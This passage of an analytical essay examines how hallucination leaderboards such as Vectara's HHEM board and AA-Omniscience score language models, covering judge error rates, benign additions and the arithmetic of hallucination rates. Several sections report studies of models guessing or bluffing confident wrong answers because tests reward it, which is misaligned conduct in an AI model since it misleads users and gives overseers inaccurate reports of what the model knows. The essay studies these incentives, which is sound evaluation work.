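*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

In Tamber and colleagues' main test, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 bad summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones (13%). If a model hallucinated in 5% of its summaries, a judge with those error rates would correctly flag 4.1% of all its summaries and wrongly flag another 12.6%, giving a published rate of about 17%. A model that hallucinated in 10% of its summaries would have a published rate of about 20%, so the two models would look nearly the same even though one hallucinates twice as often.

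This is an extreme case, because FaithBench items are unusually hard and over half of those in the test were bad. False alarms should be rarer on ordinary summaries, and Vectara's own results confirm this. As long as a judge is more likely to flag a bad summary than a clean one, the published rate can't be lower than *f*, the share of clean summaries it wrongly flags. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's published rate on the new articles is 3.3%, so HHEM wrongly flags at most 3.3% of that model's clean summaries.

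Vectara's figures for meeting transcripts allow a more realistic estimate. On the shorter transcripts, HHEM-2.3 caught 58.6% of hallucinations and had a balanced accuracy of 77.92%, which implies it flagged 2.8% of clean items. On the longer ones, it caught 73.2% of hallucinations and flagged 1.2% of clean items. The table shows the rate each set of errors would produce.

| True hallucination rate | FaithJudge's errors on FaithBench | HHEM-2.3's errors, shorter transcripts | HHEM-2.3's errors, longer transcripts |
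|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 20.1% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 26.9% | 13.9% | 15.6% |

If HHEM-2.3 performs on the leaderboard as it did on the transcripts, a published rate near 5% is about right, because the false alarms and misses cancel out. Higher published rates are too low, so a model shown at about 14% might really hallucinate in nearly a fifth of its summaries. Differences between models also shrink, so a large published gap probably reflects a larger real one.

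The judge's errors don't change the order of the models if *s* and *f* are the same for every model and *s* is larger than *f*, because a higher true rate then always gives a higher published rate. The ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose a judge catches 81% of bad summaries from either of two models, but flags 13% of the first model's clean summaries and only 7% of the second's. If the true rates are 5% and 10%, the published rates will be 16.4% and 14.4%, and the worse model will rank higher.

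FaithJudge flagged noticeably fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen models than the annotators had, so its leniency favoured some models over others. HHEM could be similarly uneven. A classifier might be more likely to flag free paraphrase than sentences that follow the article closely, or be less reliable on the style of models newer than its training data. RAGTruth's responses come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and an early Mistral model. Balanced accuracy over a whole dataset can't show whether error rates differ between models. To show that, Vectara would need to have people label a random sample of each model's summaries of the new articles and publish HHEM's misses and false alarms for each model.

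### Swapping the judge

Other leaderboards try to limit the problem by using several judges. FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind's test of answers based on a supplied document, initially used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges so that no single company's model could favour its own answers. A panel helps less with errors that all its members share. On FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues found that majority votes reached 80.7% at best, below the 84.0% of o3-mini-high alone. But on RAGTruth summaries, a vote among three different judges reached 88.0%, compared with 84.9% for the best of the three alone.

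The same researchers had three models judge their own and one another's answers on 511 items. The judges disagreed widely about how often o3-mini-high hallucinated. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of its answers (6%), o3-mini-high itself flagged 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%). The ranking barely changed between judges, though it covered only three models. Llama 4 Maverick came last under every judge, and the other two swapped places only when Gemini was judging, by a difference of two answers.

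Zhou and colleagues offer stronger evidence that rankings can stay similar when the judge changes. They had 28 models summarize conversations, broke the summaries into single facts and used a judge model to check whether the conversation supported each one. They then rescored 8,400 of the summaries with two other judges. The faithfulness rankings correlated strongly across all three judges, even though the models' scores were close, ranging from 91.0% to 96.4% of facts supported in the full study.

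This agreement between judges supports leaderboards in general, but it only partly applies to Vectara's. Zhou and colleagues tested seven possible judges against human labels, and balanced accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 87.1%. They used the three most accurate for the rankings. Good judges should agree with one another because they are all fairly close to the truth, so the result doesn't show that a weaker judge would give the same order. The 28 models also included some small ones that any competent judge would place near the bottom. At the top, GPT-5 and GPT-4o were 0.1 points apart, which the researchers did not find statistically significant.

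*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports a similar result. It used five models as judges and excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries. The judges, like the human evaluators, rated human-written summaries as more faithful than those of any model. The gap was wide, however, with human summaries beating each model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons.

Judges disagree mainly when scores are close. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI, compared four judges and found that rankings from a single judge were dependable for large differences in score but unstable for near-ties. Two of its judges picked different winners. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality. A Gemini judge and a Claude judge ranked about 8 of the pairs in opposite order. With a different Claude model, they disagreed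 on about 13, mostly in the middle of the table. Neither study is about hallucination, but a summarization leaderboard can have near-ties too, as the top of Vectara's did in August 2025.

Even complete agreement between judges, or between repeated runs of one judge, wouldn't prove their verdicts correct. A judge that always preferred the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent, whatever the quality of the answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of which of two answers was better, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most consistent when asked the same thing again, with a reliability above 0.95, but they were also the two most biased by the order in which the answers appeared.

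HHEM reads one summary at a time, so it can't have that particular bias, but the general problem still applies. A fixed classifier with a fixed cut-off should give the same summary the same verdict every time, and a habit such as leniency towards copied sentences would be just as repeatable. Norman and colleagues also found that success as a judge doesn't transfer well between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on another. HHEM-2.3's good results on short news articles and meeting transcripts are therefore weak support for its verdicts on long legal or medical texts, of which the new leaderboard contains many.

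## Is every unsupported addition an error?

Even a perfectly accurate judge would need a rule for statements that are true but missing from the article. Vectara counts them as hallucinations. Whether that is fair depends on what the reader wants from a summary, and the rule makes a large difference to some models' scores.

### Faithful, true, both or neither

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A model that writes "water is odorless" has hallucinated by their definition, though it is right about water. They told annotators not to confuse "faithful" with "factual". A summary can be both, only faithful, only factual, or neither.

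| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Article: *Rio 2* was released on April 11, 2014. Summary: *Rio 2* came out in April 2014. | Article: water has a smell. Summary: water has a smell. |
| Not faithful | Article: water has a smell. Summary: water is odorless. | Article: "Hourglass" is a song by Disclosure. *Hourglass* is an album by James Taylor. Summary: the song is on the album. |

GPT-4o made a real error in its "Hourglass" summary. The article ran together descriptions of two unrelated works with the same name, and the model treated the works as related.

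Vectara designed HHEM to separate the two rows of the table and ignore the columns. In an example on Vectara's model card for HHEM-2.1-Open, the source gives Berlin as the capital of France and the output gives Paris. HHEM scores the output 0.011 out of 1, far below the cut-off of 0.5, even though a fact-checker would accept the output and reject the source.

Readers accept some true but unfaithful statements and not others. Vectara's *HHEM v2* gives the example of a model that receives the sentence "I had a burger for lunch" and adds that Apollo 11 put astronauts on the moon. No reader would want that addition. But if an article mentions President Biden and the summary calls him Joe Biden, hardly anyone would object. Bao and colleagues call the second kind of addition a benign hallucination, meaning that the article doesn't support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and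 a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. They call other clear hallucinations unwanted. The sentence about odorless water is hard to classify because world knowledge supports it but the passage contradicts it.

### The DeepSeek-R1 case

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Vectara ran it on the leaderboard's old set of short articles. HHEM flagged 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without that kind of reasoning.

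Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also reports results from prompted judges, using Google's FACTS method with two language models at a time. Depending on the pair of judges, R1's hallucination rate was between 3.1% and 4.4%, and V3's was between 2.0% and 3.0%. R1's rate was higher under every method, but it was nearly four times V3's with HHEM and only about one and a half times V3's with the prompted judges. The two models' median HHEM scores were close, at 0.91 and 0.93, but R1's scores were much more spread out. Vectara guessed that R1 wrote many borderline summaries.

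In a follow-up article, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Vectara suspected that R1 was "overhelping", adding correct information it had been told to leave out. One source text contained only the title *Weekly Idol* and a sentence naming the show's hosts. R1 correctly described it as a South Korean television show, but the text didn't mention South Korea. R1 also called the film *Rio* "animated". It added "COVID-19" to a report of cases and deaths that didn't name the disease, and it wrote "cannabis" where a story about a police raid on a "grow house" mentioned only plants.

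To check, Vectara randomly selected 50 articles on which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five annotators reviewed both summaries of each article. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries, 33 of them benign, and in 19 of V3's, 7 of them benign. That leaves 13 for R1 and 12 for V3 that were not benign. In this sample, almost all of the difference between the models came from additions that a reader would probably accept.

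These counts can't be converted into overall hallucination rates. The sample includes only articles for which HHEM flagged one model's summary and passed the other's, and the published rates imply that these were at most about 18% of all articles. It therefore leaves out the most common outcome, in which both summaries passed. R1's figure of 46 out of 50 is so high largely because HHEM had already flagged most of those summaries. Vectara concedes that its selection may also have inflated the benign share. The sample excluded any article confusing enough to cause errors in both summaries, but could include one that led only R1 to add a fact.

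Rescaling the leaderboard's figures doesn't work either, even though the results fall within the ranges from the prompted judges. Taking 13/46 of R1's 14.3% gives 4.0%, and taking 12/19 of V3's 3.9% gives 2.5%. But HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and only 70% of V3's. Because it flagged exactly one summary in each pair, those figures imply that it passed at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries in which the annotators found hallucinations. V3's 3.9% therefore leaves out most of the hallucinations the annotators found in its sampled summaries, and HHEM's misses may explain some of the original gap between the models.

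The prompted judges passed most of R1's additions. With a plain prompt, they agreed with the annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries, while a judge that passed every summary would have agreed on 8%. Adding an instruction to reason step by step raised agreement to 17%, and telling the judges to go sentence by sentence raised it to 78%. Much of the gap between HHEM's 14.3% and the prompted judges' 3% to 4% probably comes from whether they count additions like "South Korean" as hallucinations.

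Vectara presents HHEM's sensitivity to benign additions as a reason to prefer it to a prompted judge. That makes sense for a customer who wants a summary to add nothing to the article, but it is less reassuring for anyone worried about false statements, since the open version of HHEM missed most of the unwanted hallucinations in FaithBench. A word like "animated" may be easier to catch because nothing in the article corresponds to it, whereas the "Hourglass" error rearranges details that are in the article.

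The old articles probably encouraged additions, since Bao and colleagues noticed that models often pad short passages with information from elsewhere. But R1 also did badly on the longer articles in Vectara's new leaderboard. At the November 2025 launch, its hallucination rate was above 10%, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 was close behind the leader's 3.3%. The launch figures don't separate benign additions from other hallucinations, so they can't show whether R1 was still overhelping or was misreading difficult texts.

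### The definition changes the ranking

FaithBench shows the effect more clearly, because people labelled every model's summaries of the same 75 passages. Bao and colleagues ranked the ten models three times. They first counted only summaries with unwanted hallucinations, then added those with questionable ones, where people may disagree about whether there is a hallucination, and finally added those with benign ones. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated summaries for six of the models, with each model's rank among the ten in brackets.

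| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 (1) | 53.3 (1=) | 66.7 (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0 (2) | 53.3 (1=) | 61.3 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 (3=) | 54.7 (3) | 68.0 (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0 (3=) | 61.3 (4) | 82.7 (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 (5) | 66.7 (6) | 77.3 (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0 (6) | 64.0 (5) | 69.3 (4) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from joint third to seventh when the same summaries are ranked by hallucinations of any kind instead of only unwanted ones. It had fewer summaries with unwanted hallucinations than Gemini 1.5 Flash (36 against 42), but more with hallucinations of any kind (62 against 52). Across all ten models, switching from the narrowest definition to the broadest reverses the order of 7 of the 45 pairs. Tamber and colleagues found 6 such reversals between FaithJudge and the human labels, so the choice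 of definition can matter as much as the choice between a good automatic judge and human labelers.

The exact ranks are uncertain because there are so few passages. The difference in benign additions is harder to dismiss, since they were the worst fault in 16 of Claude's summaries and 4 of Gemini's. On ordinary articles, such additions might affect Claude's rank more or less than they do here.

The benign label is also hard to apply consistently. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.749 for separating clean summaries from unwanted hallucinations and fell to 0.679 when benign became a third category. In one of their examples, a passage reports that 23% of a university's students are minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations, and the summary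 calls the student body diverse. They label this benign because it is a reasonable inference, but another reader could call it an opinion that the passage doesn't express.

Researchers who work on these tests treat benign additions inconsistently. When Bao and colleagues score hallucination detectors, they count benign summaries as clean, so a detector that flags "animated" is penalised for the behaviour that Vectara praised in HHEM. Tamber and colleagues left benign summaries out of their main test but count them as hallucinated in another. FaithJudge flagged 34 of FaithBench's 84 benign summaries, so its rates don't consistently count them as either clean or hallucinated.

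Leaderboards could publish two rates, one for benign additions and one for everything else, but the judge would then have to identify which additions are true as well as which are missing from the article. When Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to sort summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted, it classified only 10 of the 84 benign ones correctly, and they went back to two categories. Stronger judge models may now do better. Even if they don't, having people check a few hundred flagged summaries per model would give a usable estimate.

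### How good is the case for strictness?

Vectara can fairly reply that R1 was asked to stick to the text and added facts from memory anyway. Vectara's newer prompt bans inference and outside knowledge. A company building a system to answer from its own documents has good reason to want a model that follows such an instruction, particularly if the documents are more recent than the model's training data.

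The instruction is not entirely clear, though. The same prompt asks for a "factual" summary, which a model can't write if the passage says the capital of France is Berlin and the model may use nothing else. Reading any text also requires some outside knowledge. The model card for HHEM treats "I visited the United States" as consistent with "I visited Iowa", but a reader has to know that Iowa is in the United States to see that. HHEM gives the card's similar example, which infers the United States from California, a score of 0.647, which passes but not by a wide margin. The judge has to draw a line somewhere between that inference and "South Korean", and Vectara gives no rule for where.

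A second argument for strictness is that a model that fills gaps from memory will sometimes fill them wrongly, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which details came from the article. This is a good reason to discourage the habit, but it doesn't follow that benign additions are a reliable sign of harmful ones. In FaithBench, 16 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29 otherwise acceptable summaries contained benign additions, a similar rate to the 6 of 12 for Cohere's Command-R. Yet Command-R had 51 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and Claude had 36. The numbers are small, and unwanted hallucinations include misreadings as well as additions, so this is only a hint that models with similar rates of benign additions can differ in their rates of harmful ones.

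Vectara's other argument concerns regulated fields. When introducing the new articles, Vectara describes factual accuracy as "non-negotiable" in healthcare and law. A requirement for accuracy wouldn't rule out true additions, so the argument for strictness has to be that even true statements need a source in these fields.

In medicine, any unsupported addition about a particular patient should count as an error. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives the example of a summary that includes "leg ultrasound negative" when the patient's notes contain no such finding. General knowledge can't establish whether this patient had a scan, so the addition isn't benign in FaithBench's sense. Even if the patient did have one and it was negative, a doctor would wrongly believe that the notes recorded it. But the example gives no reason to penalize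 a summary for explaining that metformin is a diabetes drug. Counting only unwanted hallucinations would already catch the ultrasound claim, and the stricter rule of counting every unsupported addition would mostly add remarks like the one about metformin.

The case for treating unsupported additions as errors is stronger in law. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) describes answers from legal research tools that state the law correctly but cite a source that doesn't support the statement. It calls these answers "misgrounded" and suggests that they may do more harm than invented cases. Lawyers need an authority they can rely on, so a correct statement isn't enough if the cited source doesn't support it.

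Vectara's summaries carry no citations, but a reader will usually assume that each sentence of a summary reports what the document contains. If a summary of a lease mentions a notice period that is correct under local law but absent from the lease, a tenant may look for a clause that isn't there. The summary implies something false about the lease even though it states the law correctly. Adding "South Korean" to the summary of the *Weekly Idol* text misleads readers in the same way, though it is unlikely to harm anyone.

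Counting every unsupported addition as an error is defensible if readers understand that a summary hallucination rate measures how well a model keeps to its source text. If the source says that Berlin is the capital of France, a model has to repeat the error to comply, and correcting it to Paris counts as a hallucination. The rate also gives an invented ultrasound the same weight as the added word "animated". A buyer who needs a model to use only the source can rely on the rate directly, but someone who wants to know how often the model misinforms people would first have to find out how many of the flagged additions were true.

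## What does the rate mean when models answer from memory?

In a quiz with no source document, a true statement can't count as a hallucination. A model that calls *Weekly Idol* a South Korean show is right. Recall tests therefore avoid the dispute over benign additions and come closer to measuring how often a model misinforms people. But a model that answers from memory can also decline a question, so its hallucination rate depends on what the wrong answers are divided by. Artificial Analysis chose an unusual denominator for AA-Omniscience, which makes the published rate easy to misread.

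### The questions and the grader

The best-known forerunner is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico, and a grading model marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that people often report accuracy as SimpleQA's headline figure, although its creators did not intend that. OpenAI also has an in-house test, PersonQA, with questions about people.

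Jackson and colleagues wanted harder questions, closer to professional work. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the 6,000 questions in version 1, which cover 42 topics, from official documentation and other authoritative sources. The agent then revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, it rewrote a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case from 2020, so that only one answer would fit. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because it tested familiarity with a web page rather than with Python.

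Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many leading developers and used the results to make sure the final set was difficult. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model errs on everyday questions, most of which would be too easy for the test. The researchers also acknowledge that questions GPT-5 wrote may favor models from the GPT-5 family, and that all the questions are in English, many from American and British sources.

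Models take the test without documents, web search or other tools. The prompt's instructions are to give only the answer, and to say so clearly if the model doesn't know or needs more context: "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt doesn't specify how confident a model should be before answering or mention a penalty.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies in version 1. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human grading better than GPT-5 and two other models did, but they don't report how often it agreed. Gemini gives each reply one of four grades. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer key has 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain of the value, the grade is "not attempted".

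A hedged guess can also count as not attempted. In one example from the grading prompt, a model answers that it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the model gets no credit for naming him and no penalty for naming Goldman.

### Three scores from four counts

Suppose a model gives *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct ones and *i* incorrect ones, and abstains from *a* questions. Artificial Analysis calculates three scores:

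- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, which version 1 called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The share of all questions that the model answered wrongly is the rate multiplied by the share of questions it did not get fully right.

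At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a rate of 81%. It answered 81% of the remaining 61% of questions wrongly, or 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had an accuracy of 16% and a rate of 26%. It answered 26% of the remaining 84% wrongly, or 22% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so Opus answered about 31% of all questions wrongly.

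The table adds xAI's Grok 4 and one more measure, the share of attempted answers that were right. This measure doesn't account for partially correct answers, whose counts Jackson and colleagues don't report for each model.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong-when-not-right rate | Net score | Attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 | 50% |
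| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 42% |

Haiku ranks first by the wrong-when-not-right rate, third by net score and narrowly last by the share of attempts that were right. When it answered, it was wrong more often than right, and its wrong-when-not-right rate is low because it declined so many questions. Jackson and colleagues report that one model attempted only 42% of the questions while every other model attempted at least 65%. Haiku's figures are consistent only with the 42% attempt rate.

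(The launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. It also describes the rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers and abstentions, without the partially correct ones, which might account for the difference.)

The best measure depends on what happens after a model declines. If a company's software passes declined questions to a search engine, Haiku's caution is useful, and Jackson and colleagues recommend such models for that purpose. Someone who must rely on the model's answer alone would do better with Claude 4.1 Opus.

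The launch results also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones generally had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. This is some evidence that the rate measures something other than knowledge, but it still depends on knowledge through its denominator.

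### A rate that rises while errors fall

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate covers only the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, and 86% of 43% is 37%. So out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly and 37 wrongly, and it declined or partially answered the other six.

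GPT-5 answered 49 in 100 questions wrongly, and GPT-5.5 made about a quarter fewer errors. But GPT-5.5's wrong-when-not-right rate was five points higher. It answered more questions correctly, so the number of questions it did not get right fell by a larger proportion than its errors did.

Suppose a model answers 40 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. It then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, so it now has 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, and its rate is 30/40, or 75%. The model is more useful and makes no new errors, but it looks much worse to anyone who sees only the hallucination rate. If it had instead learned the answers to 20 of the questions it used to get wrong, its rate would have fallen to 25%.

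Rivals of GPT-5.5 did make fewer errors. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives net scores of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. The two rivals' rates were 50% and 36%. With the net score *N* and the rate *H* written as fractions, a model's accuracy is

(*N* + *H*) / (1 + *H*).

Gemini therefore answered about 55% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, and Claude answered about 46% correctly and 20% wrongly. The order from best to worst is GPT-5.5, Gemini, Claude by accuracy; Gemini, Claude, GPT-5.5 by net score; and Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.5 by the rate. The rate correctly ranks GPT-5.5 as giving the most wrong answers, but it exaggerates the gap with Claude, because GPT-5.5's rate was 2.4 times Claude's while it gave about 1.9 times as many wrong answers.

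### Version 1.1 and its leaders

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, and added some new ones, which halved the set to 3,000. It also corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. The grader is now OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so a drop from version 1 doesn't mean a model has got worse.

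At the start of November 2026, a different model led on each measure. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%.

The same arithmetic gives some of the missing figures. Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly to get a net score of 46, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, but it was outside the top three by net score, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions fully right.

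The denominator also affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. If Fable 5.1 raised its accuracy by one point by learning the answers to questions it had declined, the index would gain 0.10 points from the higher accuracy and lose about 0.11 from the higher hallucination rate. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that a top model could learn new facts without improving its overall score.

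### When does it pay to answer?

The choice between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of every 100 questions, Fable gets about 9 more right than Gemini and about 17 more wrong. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

The net score treats the harm and the good as equal. If a model has a chance *q* of being right, it gains one point with probability *q* by answering and loses one point with probability 1 − *q*. Its expected score is

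*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero, so a model should answer when *q*, its chance of being right, is above one half. If a wrong answer lost *L* points instead, the model should answer only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty.

Plain accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining, however unsure it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive is one reason hallucinations persist, because developers train and select models with tests that teach them to guess. Kalai and colleagues (2026) looked at ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.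 They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, but it answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% wrongly and declined most of the rest.

Jackson and colleagues cite the 2025 paper as a reason for penalizing errors in AA-Omniscience. Their net score corrects the incentive to guess wildly, but they chose the one-point penalty, and a different one would change the ranking. The table rescores the launch models under different penalties.

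| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude 4.1 Opus | Grok 4 | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 39 | 39 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| 3 | −58 | −78 | −109 | −50 |

Haiku moves from last to first when the penalty for a wrong answer rises from half a point to three points. Kalai and colleagues consider a threshold of one half better than zero but not right for every use. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry.

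A model that never answered would have a net score of zero and a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible. Jackson and colleagues point out that its net score would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch, because only three scored above zero. No real model behaved like this. The researchers suggest that a future edition could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would put more models above the silent one in the net ranking but wouldn't change the hallucination rate. Answering a question never gives a model a better hallucination rate than declining it, even if the answer is certain to be right.

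The AA-Omniscience prompt also doesn't mention the one-point penalty, so models get no guidance on how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating the scoring rule by running four models on SimpleQA with and without it. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 improved by smaller amounts. A low net score can therefore partly reflect a wrong assumption about the scoring, which a sentence in the prompt would correct.

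### Is a wrong answer a bluff?

In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis described the hallucination rate as "how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge". The company later wrote that GPT-5.5, with a rate of 86%, is more likely to answer when it does not "know" the answer. If this interpretation is correct, the rate measures bluffing, which is close to measuring honesty.

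Many of the wrong answers are probably guesses. Kalai and colleagues explain why models can produce plausible wrong answers. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and text about someone's birthday usually contains a date. The model can learn a date that appears many times in the training data, but if the date appears only once, no general pattern would help the model work it out, so it tends to produce one that merely looks right. For a simplified version of this problem, they prove that the error rate can't be much lower than the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline instead. The questions in AA-Omniscience cover facts that only an expert would be likely to know, many of which are probably rare in training data.

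A test of GPT-5-mini provides more direct evidence. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it almost never declined to answer. Its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. By Artificial Analysis' formula, its hallucination rate would have gone from 25% to 98%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so declining had been the better response. o4-mini answered nearly everything without this instruction and got almost the same results, which suggests that it was guessing too.

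But some wrong answers are sincere mistakes, as when a model names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate however the question is worded. Asking more than once is one way to tell these mistakes from guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that when its researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different wrong answers, so it was evidently guessing.

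Kalai and colleagues did this on a large scale, although they were testing a way to reduce hallucination rather than classifying errors. Each of the four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The published accuracies and net scores show how many wrong answers remained.

| Model | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Share that survived |
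|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | about a third |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | about a third |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | about a third |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | about two-thirds |

By this test, most of the errors by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok look like guesses, while most of Claude's look like settled mistakes. The test is imperfect because a model can make the same guess twice, and Claude may have been more lenient than the others in judging its own answers consistent. Still, if the kinds of error differ this much between models, two models with the same hallucination rate could bluff at very different rates.

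A model may also answer when it is probably right but not certain. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model takes a 100-question test. It is certain of 20 answers, has a 60% chance of being right on another 50, and has a 10% chance on each of the remaining 30. To maximize its net score, it should answer the first 70 questions and decline the rest. On average it would get 50 right and 20 wrong, for a net score of 30 and a hallucination rate of 40%. Artificial Analysis describes such errors as cases in which the model "should have refused", but if the model had answered only the 20 questions it was certain of, its net score would have fallen to 20 as its hallucination rate fell to 0%.

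Models do seem to overestimate their chances of being right, though. Kalai and colleagues also told the four models about rules equivalent to penalties of three and nine points. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Each had a negative score at both penalties and would have done better by declining every question. A model that has been told the penalty and still answers too often may be misjudging its chances, which is a calibration failure and need not involve bluffing. It could also be failing to act on the rule.

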